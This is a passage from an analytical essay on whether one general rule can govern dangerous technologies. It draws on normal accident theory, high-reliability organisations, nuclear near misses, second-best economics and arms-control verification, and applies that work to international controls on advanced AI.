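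His theory uses two features. A technology is interactively complex if small failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand in time. It is tightly coupled if a failure spreads quickly and leaves little room to pause, improvise or use a substitute.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011) recounts the accident. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started but pushed against valves that a maintenance crew had left closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two warning lights. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it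 was shut while a third of the coolant escaped. All of this began within 13 seconds. The operators then made things worse by following their training and cutting back the emergency water.

According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of them separately. Together they melted more than half of the reactor core.

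Perrow concluded that tightly coupled systems and complex systems need different people in charge. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the whole, so the system needs central control and operators who stick to procedure. In a complex system, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to depart from procedure. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can mostly run themselves. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators must avoid doing anything the engineers have not analysed, but must also respond at once to events the engineers never imagined.

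If Perrow is right, the blueprint view fails even for a single function, because preventing accidents requires one structure in some technologies and the opposite structure in others. His theory would also support the conditional view, since it is a rule for matching structures to a technology's features. When a technology has both features, the rule is to change the technology or give it up.

Perrow made his recommendations by comparing each technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of the alternatives. He thought people should abandon technologies with high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would have restricted some marine transport and DNA research, and would have tolerated and improved chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road travel.

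These judgements depend on many facts besides a technology's complexity and coupling. A 1985 review of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called his discussion of economic consequences "vague and superficial" and complained that he gave only a few pages to ordinary pollution. Pollution matters to his conclusion because he offered safe coal-fired plants as an alternative to nuclear power, and burning coal harms people even without an accident. With nuclear weapons, the difficulty is political. A state may be willing to give them up only if its rivals do too, and a theory of accidents does not show how to arrange that.

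The theory also explains fewer disasters than one might expect. In December 1984, months after the book came out, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Perrow had been willing to tolerate chemical plants. *Accidents, Normal* does not count Bhopal or the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl as a true system accident, because both involved large, avoidable mistakes by people. It attributes preventable accidents to pressure to keep production going, investigators with an interest in blaming the operators, and companies that leave the public to suffer the consequences.

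After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster, Perrow (2011) still held that such accidents will inevitably occur in complex, tightly coupled systems. This is hard to test because it doesn't specify when an accident should happen. In 1984 he had explained the lack of worse reactor accidents by saying there had not been enough time for them. When Three Mile Island failed, the industry had 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of those came from plants as large.

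Some engineers think Perrow gave up too soon on making dangerous systems safer. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that he considered only one way to do it, redundancy, or adding backups. They agree with him that backups add complexity and sometimes cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity or separate parts that would otherwise affect each other. They can also limit the damage from accidents whose causes they failed to predict, as a ship's designer does by providing lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink.

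The lifeboats are a good argument for general preparation, but they work because passengers need to stay out of the water however a ship sinks. To prepare for an unknown technology in the same way, a designer would have to know what its disasters have in common.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

While Perrow was explaining why accidents had to happen, other researchers were studying organisations that seemed to avoid them. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). The crews launch and land jets on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs. Many of the sailors are about twenty years old, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

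An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking person on deck has a duty to stop the flying immediately if something looks dangerous, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes him for being wrong, and if he is right he is often publicly congratulated. Officers plan the next day's flights mainly by arguing and negotiating, and use direct orders only when they cannot agree. The carrier combines central and local control, which Perrow considered difficult and perhaps impossible.

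The crews also use a lot of redundancy. Before each landing, separate teams adjust the four engines that control the stopping cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people may listen to the settings, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had caught aircraft this way 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that lost a plane. Experienced crew members estimated from memory that the whole fleet had perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years, but the navy did not document errors that somebody corrected in time.

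Researchers drew up lists of practices from cases like these. The list in *High reliability organizations* (2019) includes redundancy, authority for people on the spot to respond to danger, a strong safety culture, continuous training, and learning from accidents and near misses. If these practices worked for any hazardous technology, they would be the best candidate yet for the kind of design the blueprint view proposes.

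Dulac and colleagues doubt that the cases support this. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime also has slack, since the crew can usually delay or divert a plane. Neither system would then be both complex and tightly coupled, so their good records would support Perrow. Dulac and colleagues add that the accident rate in carrier landings is high compared with many other dangerous activities.

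The two sides disagree about what counts as tight coupling. Rochlin and colleagues observed deck operations that moved too fast for anyone to consult a superior. That sounds tightly coupled, even if a circling aircraft can wait. Defenders of either theory can classify a doubtful case to suit their theory, and any conditional rule that relies on features people cannot measure has this weakness.

Conflicting goals are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the carriers. A carrier can delay a peacetime exercise until the weather improves and lose little. Most organisations that handle dangerous technology have other purposes, such as selling a product or winning a war. Dulac and colleagues describe how NASA gave its space shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline, while managers were telling them that safety came first. Another problem is that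 the original studies covered subunits that did not necessarily represent the whole organisation, as the later book *Organizing for Reliability* notes. Flight operations, for example, are only one part of what a carrier's crew does.

The high-reliability researchers wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, which is rarely true of people developing new technologies. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* considers this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI as capable as the most able people. Engineers who build a sensor for a spacecraft know exactly what it should do, what conditions it will face and why it should work. Nobody could write a specification that exact for an AI that founds and runs a company, because the kind of business the company will go into may not exist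 yet.

Engineers could try to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law, but the post argues that nobody knows how to guarantee even this with an engineer's level of confidence. It still regards the engineering practices as the bare minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation, and concludes that researchers must somehow reach the understanding that the practices require. High-reliability practices may therefore apply as aims to any dangerous technology, but an organisation can carry them out only once it knows its technology well.

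### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured high reliability theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accident. Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and other episodes, including the crash of a bomber near Thule in Greenland in 1968.

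One night during the crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the signal for pilots to take off. They were heading for the runway in interceptors carrying nuclear weapons when an officer drove out to stop them. A system for protecting the bases had nearly sent up armed aircraft whose pilots would have believed a war had begun.

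The Thule bomber was itself a backup. Its crew was watching an early-warning radar station from the air so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a communications failure. A fire broke out on board, and the plane crashed on the sea ice a few kilometres from the base. If it had hit the radar station, commanders could have lost contact with the station and the bomber at once, as they would have expected in an attack.

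Adding backups may achieve little when a single event can disable them all. Suppose a safety device fails once in 100 emergencies. Two devices that fail independently will both fail once in 10,000. But if a fire, for example, disables both devices once in 1,000 emergencies, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 900. A third device that is vulnerable to the same fire improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, and a hundredth would hardly change it. Each new device may also cause accidents.

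In a short summary titled *Limits of safety*, Sagan lists three limits on the safety of nuclear weapons: hidden shared failures of this kind, tight coupling, and the narrow interests of members of these organisations, which hinder learning from accidents and near-accidents. He expects states that are new to nuclear weapons to face even greater risks.

*Accidents, Normal* reports that Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate, but the paper is an account of the rival theory. The evidence does not settle whether he was right, because every near miss includes both a failure and a recovery. A high-reliability researcher could point out that the officer at Volk Field acted on his own judgement, just as a sailor on a carrier deck would. Since none of these episodes ended in a nuclear explosion, we cannot tell how much the outcomes were due to luck.

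Sagan's findings count against any blueprint that consists mainly of adding layers of protection. A conditional rule can account for them by recommending a backup only where it will fail for different reasons from the system it backs up. But someone has to know those reasons, and if people in the organisation hide their failures, neither a general theorist nor a specialist will find out.

### When a good rule makes things worse

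The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster found a general reason why improving one part of a system can damage the whole. According to their 1956 theory of the second best, when an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

Suppose one company sells a product that harms people who neither make it nor buy it. Buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs the company 20 to make and does 40 worth of damage to those outsiders. Society gains from another unit only if the buyer values it at more than the full cost of 60. The price falls to 60 when output reaches 40, so the best output is 40 units.

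The monopolist ignores the damage, but happens to produce the same amount. To sell more, it must lower its price on every unit, so another unit brings in only 100 − 2Q. It stops at 40 units, where this revenue equals its own cost of 20. Buyers value those units at 3,200 in total, and the full cost is 40 × 60 = 2,400, so society's net benefit is 800.

Now suppose a regulator introduces competition because monopoly is inefficient. Rival companies push the price down to 20, and output rises to 80. Buyers value the 80 units at 4,800, but the full cost is also 80 × 60 = 4,800, so the net benefit is zero.

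The regulator might instead charge companies for the damage. The table shows the effect of each reform, counting the charge as a transfer to the public rather than a loss.

| Policy | Output with a monopoly | Net benefit with a monopoly | Output with competition | Net benefit with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for damage | 40 | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Charge of 40 per unit | 20 | 600 | 40 | 800 |

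Both reforms are standard advice, but each does harm if the regulator adopts it alone. Together they return society to the 800 it started with. But if the damage were less than 20 per unit, competition would be better than monopoly even without a charge. A regulator can't use a general theory of competition to decide whether to encourage competition in a dangerous industry, because the answer depends on how dangerous the product is.

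The theory applies beyond markets. Two hostile states may both be safer if both disarm, but if one cannot be trusted to do so, the other could invite an attack by disarming. Even the basic functions of an institution can interact in this way. Monitoring is valuable when inspectors keep secrets, but an agency that finds every dangerous laboratory and then leaks the list could leave everyone worse off than if nobody had looked. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theory affects both which abstract principles people should adopt and how they should put them into practice.

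A defender of general rules might reply that they are still the best guess for a regulator who knows nothing about the interactions. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made a similar argument in 1977. Suppose the ideal setting of some policy has moved, but nobody knows in which direction. If the damage grows faster the further the policy is from the ideal, a step in the wrong direction does more harm than a step in the right direction does good, so the regulator should keep to the textbook setting.

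Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, replies that, by the same reasoning, regulators should stay wherever they happen to be, since real governments rarely start from the textbook setting. He gives an example with three goods that matter equally to consumers. If one carries a 10 per cent tax that nobody can remove, abolishing a tax of up to 9.6 per cent on another lowers welfare. If the fixed tax is 100 per cent, the same is true of abolishing a tax of up to 61 per cent. He also rejects Ng's assumption about how damage grows, and concludes that ignorance creates no general presumption in favour of any policy.

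This is a problem for the blueprint view, but its implications for the conditional view are less clear. Lipsey's *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) describes a case that looks like a conditional rule. A small country makes one good and imports two others, and it cannot change the duty on one of the imports. If people tend to use the other import together with the home-made good, the best duty on it is higher than the fixed one. If it is a substitute for both other goods, the best duty is lower than the fixed one but still above zero. If people tend to use the two imports together, the country should subsidise the second import. A designer who knows which of these relationships holds can look up the best policy.

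But this case has only three goods and one fixed distortion. Lipsey lists nine broad classes of distortion in real economies, even before considering technological change, and he thinks the true rules would be far too complex to use. Critics had suggested that regulators could treat parts of the economy separately where those parts don't affect each other. Lipsey accepts the reasoning but says he knows of few, if any, proven cases. If dangerous technologies interact with their surroundings as much as parts of the economy do, the conditional view could turn into the case-by-case view.

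*Handbook* rules may fail for this reason, but the theory does not show how often. It proves that interactions can reverse the effect of a reform, but does not establish how large they are in any given case. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as useful on a blackboard but incapable of helping with real public issues. That seems too harsh, since Lipsey gives the practical advice to make small improvements in particular situations, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement. The conditional view can still hold if a few interactions matter much more than the rest, and only evidence about actual technologies can show whether they do.

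### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Even a regulator who understood all the interactions in principle would still need to know the current facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship with room for more cargo. Prices allow people to use this knowledge without reporting it to anyone. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it without knowing why.

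The political scientist James Scott applied a similar argument to governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials find it easier to govern things they can count and compare, so they simplify what they govern. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with easily measured rows of a single species. The first crop grew well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. Scott argued that such plans leave out the practical knowledge people gain by doing the work.

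Aircraft carriers depend on this kind of knowledge. Rochlin and colleagues write that "no armchair designer" could set out all the tasks on a carrier and how they depend on one another. When jets replaced propeller planes and the angled deck replaced the straight one, crews had no books on how to fit the new equipment into their routines, and they learned at sea. Even ships of the same class differ enough that each crew has to discover how best to position aircraft on its own deck. The manuals mostly record past errors, which helps crews avoid them but gives little help in running the whole ship well.

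Such knowledge takes time to build and is easy to lose. One carrier lost two weeks of training to save money and had to finish training during a difficult exercise, which visibly raised the risks. When the Soviet Union was fitting out a large carrier, the researchers estimated that its navy would still need several rounds of training, each lasting perhaps two or three years, before it approached Western performance.

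The local-knowledge argument seriously damages a blueprint that fixes tools and parameters from the centre, but it does less harm to the conditional view. Two aircraft carriers of the same class would look identical on any list of features, yet their crews need different procedures. Both still use cables to stop aircraft and allow any sailor to halt flying. A conditional rule can recommend the tool and leave the details of its use to people on site. It fails only if the choice of tool also depends on things that nobody can put into words.

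Local knowledge also has weaknesses when a technology could cause a catastrophe. The people who know most about a laboratory may also gain most from skipping safety precautions, while outsiders bear most of the risk. As the monopoly example shows, Hayek's prices do not correct this, because they do not include the damage to outsiders.

People cannot learn by practice to prevent something that has never happened to them. An aircraft carrier's crew may make several hundred cable settings in a day and soon finds out about its mistakes. A laboratory that has never had a pathogen escape gets no such feedback, and its staff may think it is safe when it has only been lucky. Piccard describes a similar mistake at NASA. Chunks of insulation had struck several space shuttles without destroying them, and people came to believe that the risk must be small, until *Columbia* was lost in 2003.

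## Which features of a technology decide which controls can work?

A conditional rule needs a short list of features. Those the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum mentioned can be reduced to four: accessibility (how many actors can obtain the technology), replicability (how cheaply they can copy it), integration (how widely the economy and the armed forces use it) and deployment incentives (what its owners gain by using it early). Each feature helps some controls work and makes others fail.

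### Four features

Licensing and input control work through suppliers, so they depend on how accessible the technology is. Suppose each licensed supplier has a 99 per cent chance of turning away a dangerous customer, independently of the others. A customer who tries them all will fail about 90 per cent of the time if there are 10 suppliers, about 37 per cent of the time if there are 100, and almost never if there are 1,000. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, counts fewer than ten countries that supply reactors and the technology for making fissile material. DNA is harder to control. Trager (2022) explains in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that most companies that make DNA to order voluntarily screen their customers and the sequences they request, but a customer with bad intentions can go to one that doesn't.

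Accessibility depends on skill as well as materials. About a decade ago, Harris observed that people outside traditional laboratories could modify pathogens more cheaply than ever, but that producing an effective weapon was still much harder than most people believed.

How easily a technology can be replicated decides whether counting and guarding it helps. If someone steals plutonium, the stock weighs less. But someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, and someone who takes a drop of bacterial culture can grow more. An inventory check will probably not reveal that the file or the culture was taken, so the control has to work before the first copy gets out. Some technologies are only partly replicable. Trager points out that the software for autonomous weapons is easy to copy, while a large swarm of armed drones still takes a lot of hardware. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible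 Goods* notes that public information about AI has no physical chokepoint, although cloud computing still runs on a limited number of processors.

Easy copying also weakens liability. A court can make a culprit pay only if somebody can identify them, which is harder when thousands of people hold identical copies. States can often use cyber weapons without being identified, and Harris gives this as one reason they have been unwilling to ban these weapons.

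When a technology is integrated into many civilian uses, a ban hurts everyone who relies on it. Inspections also become dangerous for the country that hosts them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives the example of a treaty limiting armed drones. To check that a civilian factory is not secretly making them, foreign inspectors would have to go inside, where they might also learn how the company designs its power systems and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

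Deployment incentives matter most for bans. Trager argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. Autonomous weapons look more useful, and after eight years of UN talks about them, governments barely managed to agree in 2021 on ten more days of discussion.

The incentive to deploy also determines how much an inspection system can achieve. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two payoffs, which must be a slip, because each state would then hold back whatever the other did.) Holding back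 is the better choice if the rival has at least a one in nine chance of doing the same, so even crude inspections might give enough reassurance. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be at least one in two. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would hold back, so the treaty would also need penalties.

### Detection and disclosure

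Vaynman and Volpe have made the most systematic attempt to make predictions from features like these. They start from a dilemma in arms control. Members of a treaty need enough information to detect cheating, but a state will refuse inspections that reveal too much about its other weapons and industries.

They argue that two features determine how bad this dilemma is. The first is distinguishability, the ease of telling military uses from civilian ones. They judge it by a technology's physical properties, whether its military and civilian versions follow the same development path, how each side deploys them, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect violations.

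The second feature is integration, which they judge by how many uses the technology has and how cheap each additional unit is. They judge this separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, each inspection is a greater security risk because the technology sits next to many other things that a state wants to hide. For example, inspecting shipyards to enforce a limit on battleships could expose other naval and commercial vessels.

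This example uses invented numbers to show how the two features combine. Suppose a treaty needs 1 unit of monitoring if the technology is easy to distinguish and 5 if it is not, and each unit places a burden on the inspected state of 1 if the technology has few uses and 5 if it has many. The total burden is then 1 in the best case, 25 in the worst, and 5 in the two mixed cases. A treaty worth 10 to each state would be acceptable in every case except the worst, and a treaty worth 30 would be acceptable in all four.

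Vaynman and Volpe make a prediction for each combination:

- **High distinguishability, low integration:** the best prospects, because states can choose among many ways to verify an agreement.
- **Low distinguishability, high integration:** a "dead zone", where states reject nearly every option because adequate monitoring would reveal too much.
- **Low distinguishability, low integration:** modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities.
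- **High distinguishability, high integration:** modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence services or restricting where and when inspectors can go.

### Twenty-four technologies

To test these predictions, they needed a complete list of military technologies. No accepted list existed, so they compiled one of every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, from torpedoes and railcars to lasers and cyber weapons. They checked it against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and used histories of failed negotiations to find technologies that no agreement covered.

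The list has 24 technologies. Five of them (rockets, space systems, biological weapons, drones and firearms) changed their features over time and count as two episodes each, for a total of 29. For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe coded the two features and then looked at whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it included, and whether the negotiators had struggled with detection or disclosure.

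The table gives the number of episodes in each group and how many of them produced an agreement of any kind.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Low | High | 5 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 6 | 3 |
| High | High | 16 | 16 |

The prospects for control are best for long-range rockets from 1970 onward and space technology before 1970. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, space technology from 1970 and biotechnology from 1953. The only agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

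States reached agreements on three of the six technologies that had few uses but whose harmful uses were hard to distinguish from legitimate ones: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology. They reached none on the other three, which were early firearms, hypersonic vehicles and rockets before 1970. States accepted intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology, but the early ban on biological weapons covered only their use in battle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also treats chemical weapons as evidence that controls can work when harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use.

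The largest group consists mostly of conventional weapons. Three of its 16 episodes involved only terms imposed on defeated powers, which are weak evidence about voluntary cooperation. In the other 13, states protected their secrets much as Vaynman and Volpe predicted. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction by its heavy armour and large guns. The Korean armistice allowed inspectors to count weapons, but only at designated ports of entry.

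Vaynman and Volpe themselves rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as contradicting it.

### Missiles and satellites

Something else about the technologies could explain the results of this comparison. Two technologies that changed over time provide a better test.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but according to a 1962 intelligence estimate, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both military and civilian sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

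The two kinds of rocket then became easier to tell apart. Space launchers grew larger, kept using liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites with a lot of supporting equipment, while both militaries began putting their missiles in hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily distinguish the two. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles in the SALT negotiations of the 1970s.

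This success has other possible explanations. The Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a reason to manage nuclear risks, but it came before both the failed and the successful talks, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Satellite surveillance improved between the talks, though Vaynman and Volpe note that the 1971 estimate relied on physical differences between the rockets. Parity between the two nuclear forces is harder to rule out because it arrived at about the same time as the new silos. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity made an agreement more attractive, but argue that it would not have solved the inspection problem.

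Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Early military and civilian satellites looked different from each other and had few uses. A 1966 American report concluded that a programme to put bombs in orbit would be extremely difficult to conceal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without provisions for verification.

During the 1970s, engineers built more spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting, and companies began to use them for shipping and surveying. The United States and the Soviet Union both saw that a race to build anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely, but talks about limiting them failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

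In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban without inspections, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could reveal secrets about American forces and civilian space systems.

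Bad relations between the superpowers don't fully explain these failures, because the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the satellite talks were stalling, and agreed on a complex system of missile inspections in 1987. But space technology became harder to distinguish and more widely used in the same decade, so this case cannot show which change mattered more. This is less of a problem in the missile case, because long-range rockets still had few uses when the two governments reached their agreements.

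### How far to trust the result

Vaynman and Volpe coded the features themselves, using only "high" and "low", and they knew how the negotiations had ended. They published their criteria, but other people can still reach different codings. *The Tragedy of Productivity* looks at the material and treats nuclear technology as separable because enrichment levels differ by purpose, while Vaynman and Volpe look at the factory and code the technology as indistinguishable because the same plant can enrich uranium for either purpose.

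Chemical weapons and biological weapons after 1953 are a bigger problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe code them identically, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they place chemical weapons among the technologies with few uses because their military role was narrow, and biological weapons in the dead zone even though their military role was narrow too. Chemical weapons would be a clear counterexample if they belonged in the dead zone, since states agreed on intrusive inspections, and the lack of verification for biological weapons would be an anomaly if they belonged in the other group. Trager's explanation is that states wanted monitoring for chemical weapons because they considered them more effective on the battlefield. If so, the difference comes from incentives to deploy the weapons, which the codes don't measure.

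The table also suggests that distinguishability matters more than integration to whether states reach an agreement. All 18 episodes with high distinguishability produced an agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. Among the 18, integration affected only how states monitored the agreement. Among the 11, states reached an agreement in 3 of the 6 episodes outside the dead zone and 1 of the 5 inside it. Moving chemical weapons into the dead zone would change this to 2 of 5 outside and 2 of 6 inside, so there are too few cases to rely much on that comparison.

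Some predictions are also hard to prove wrong. If the predicted prospects for a technology are "modest", both success and failure fit the theory, and the failed missile talks of 1964 count as strong support. That is fair in this case because the archives show that detection was the obstacle, but having predictions that fit either outcome makes the count of 23 supporting episodes weaker evidence than it seems.

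Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics, the balance of power and enforcement also affect arms control, but their theory holds these equal to try to isolate the effect of technology. A designer can't hold them equal. The lack of any agreement limiting motor vehicles counts as strong support for the dead zone, but it may reflect little demand for one.

Distinguishing military from civilian uses may not be enough either, because a treaty can ban one weapon and permit another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25. The 1987 missile treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two missiles looked identical from the outside and differed in their warheads. Although both were clearly military, inspectors still had the difficult task of telling them apart.

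### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect insurmountable challenges in controlling military AI by treaty. They think military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to the inner workings of AI systems. But AI is likely to become part of many other weapons and products, so states would fear that even limited access could expose their secrets.

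This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but the 29 episodes do not test it directly. The study excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, along with components, support systems and means of production, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an "enabling technology". They say that including these technologies would have strengthened the result, because most would be indistinguishable and highly integrated, and no international agreement limits them. But they concede that states had little to gain from limiting most of them. The absence of a treaty limiting electricity, for example, is weak evidence about whether a treaty could limit AI, because few governments have wanted to limit electricity.

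Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be different. It would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, so observers could distinguish it from ordinary civilian AI. No economy would depend on superintelligence before somebody built it. A state could also keep the computers that train the system away from those that run its military AI, so that inspectors would learn less. They add that avoiding a race would be so valuable that states might accept some loss of secrecy, just as a state would accept a treaty that brought it a benefit of 30 and a loss of 25 from monitoring.

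Their argument depends on superintelligence requiring very large, concentrated data centres. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many smaller sites or find much more efficient methods. A regime could also start from the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens them to nuclear material because both are countable, expensive and produced by a concentrated supply chain. But regulators who count chips would still have to find out what the owners are doing with them.

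For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. States could agree not to attack one another's power grids with cyber weapons, for example, without trying to verify who has such weapons. They note that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for a power cut, but it would be a poor way to control a technology whose first use could kill a large share of the world's population.

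### Other lists of features

Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, wanted to assess technologies while they were still emerging. His edited book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012) rated 14 recent technologies in biology and chemistry as high, medium or low on two sets of criteria. The risk of misuse depended on accessibility, ease of misuse, the size of the possible harm and how soon it could happen. The technology's "governability" depended on:

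- its maturity;
- how many scientific disciplines it combined;
- whether it consisted mainly of hardware or of information;
- how fast it was advancing;
- how far it had spread internationally.

Michael Moodie reviews the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. Only chemical microprocess devices, which are miniature chemical reactors, scored high on both risk and governability, so Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak made controls on them their top priority. Five other technologies, including the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mixture of high and medium scores.

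But a high governability score does not show which control would work. Sprinkle (2013), in a review also called *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, points out that these devices could produce useful quantities of a chemical weapon in a very small space, and that remote sensors would detect nothing resembling a chemical plant. A government might be able to license the companies that sell the devices, but remote surveillance would fail. Moodie similarly complains that the framework as a whole repeatedly calls for tailored packages of measures but gives almost no guidance on how to choose them, apart from remarks such as one that formal regulation is more likely to be worthwhile when governability is high.

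Moodie also doubts that another group of equally good experts would have given the same scores. Even the contributors had trouble with some of the categories. One of them, Alexander Kelle, objected to separating hardware from information because DNA is both.

A historical chapter in Tucker's book gives a reason to look beyond a technology's features. The insecticide Amiton led to a family of nerve agents. Its chemistry made this possible, but it happened only because people in government and industry worked to turn Amiton into a weapon. None of Tucker's nine criteria covers what a technology's owners would gain from using it, and Moodie criticises the framework for assuming that someone will have bad intentions.

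*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses those gains to model how long an agreement can last. In the model, two rival countries agree to pause the development of advanced AI. The agreement is sustainable as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up and the less time its rival would have to respond. Deterring cheating then requires better monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth.

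Gan examines a proposal to pause development for five years. In Gan's main example, one country starts six months behind the leader. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but after two years it would need only 5.74. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost once this time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the monitoring cost moves that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start.

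These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. Gan also counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the security risk of inspections, which is half of Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Including that risk would shorten the agreement's life further. The general mechanism is still plausible, and it means a control that suits a technology today may not suit it in two years, even if everyone obeys the rules.

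### A general rule or a list of cases?

Harris concludes that a common approach to governing nuclear, biological and information technology is "not feasible". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* also finds that no single approach can deal with the risks of different dual-use technologies. These conclusions count against the blueprint view but don't establish the case-by-case view. Harris explains the differences by comparing all three technologies on the same characteristics, such as their materials, their civilian uses and the effort needed to turn them into weapons. Trager thinks each technology needs a tailored solution, but that they have enough in common to justify permanent international bodies that could handle new technologies as they appear.

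Vaynman and Volpe go further and propose a rule for predicting, from a technology's features, which kinds of monitoring will be acceptable to states. The rule is itself general, so if it works, the conditional view is right. The missile case is the best evidence that it works, because an agreement without inspections became possible once a relevant feature had changed.

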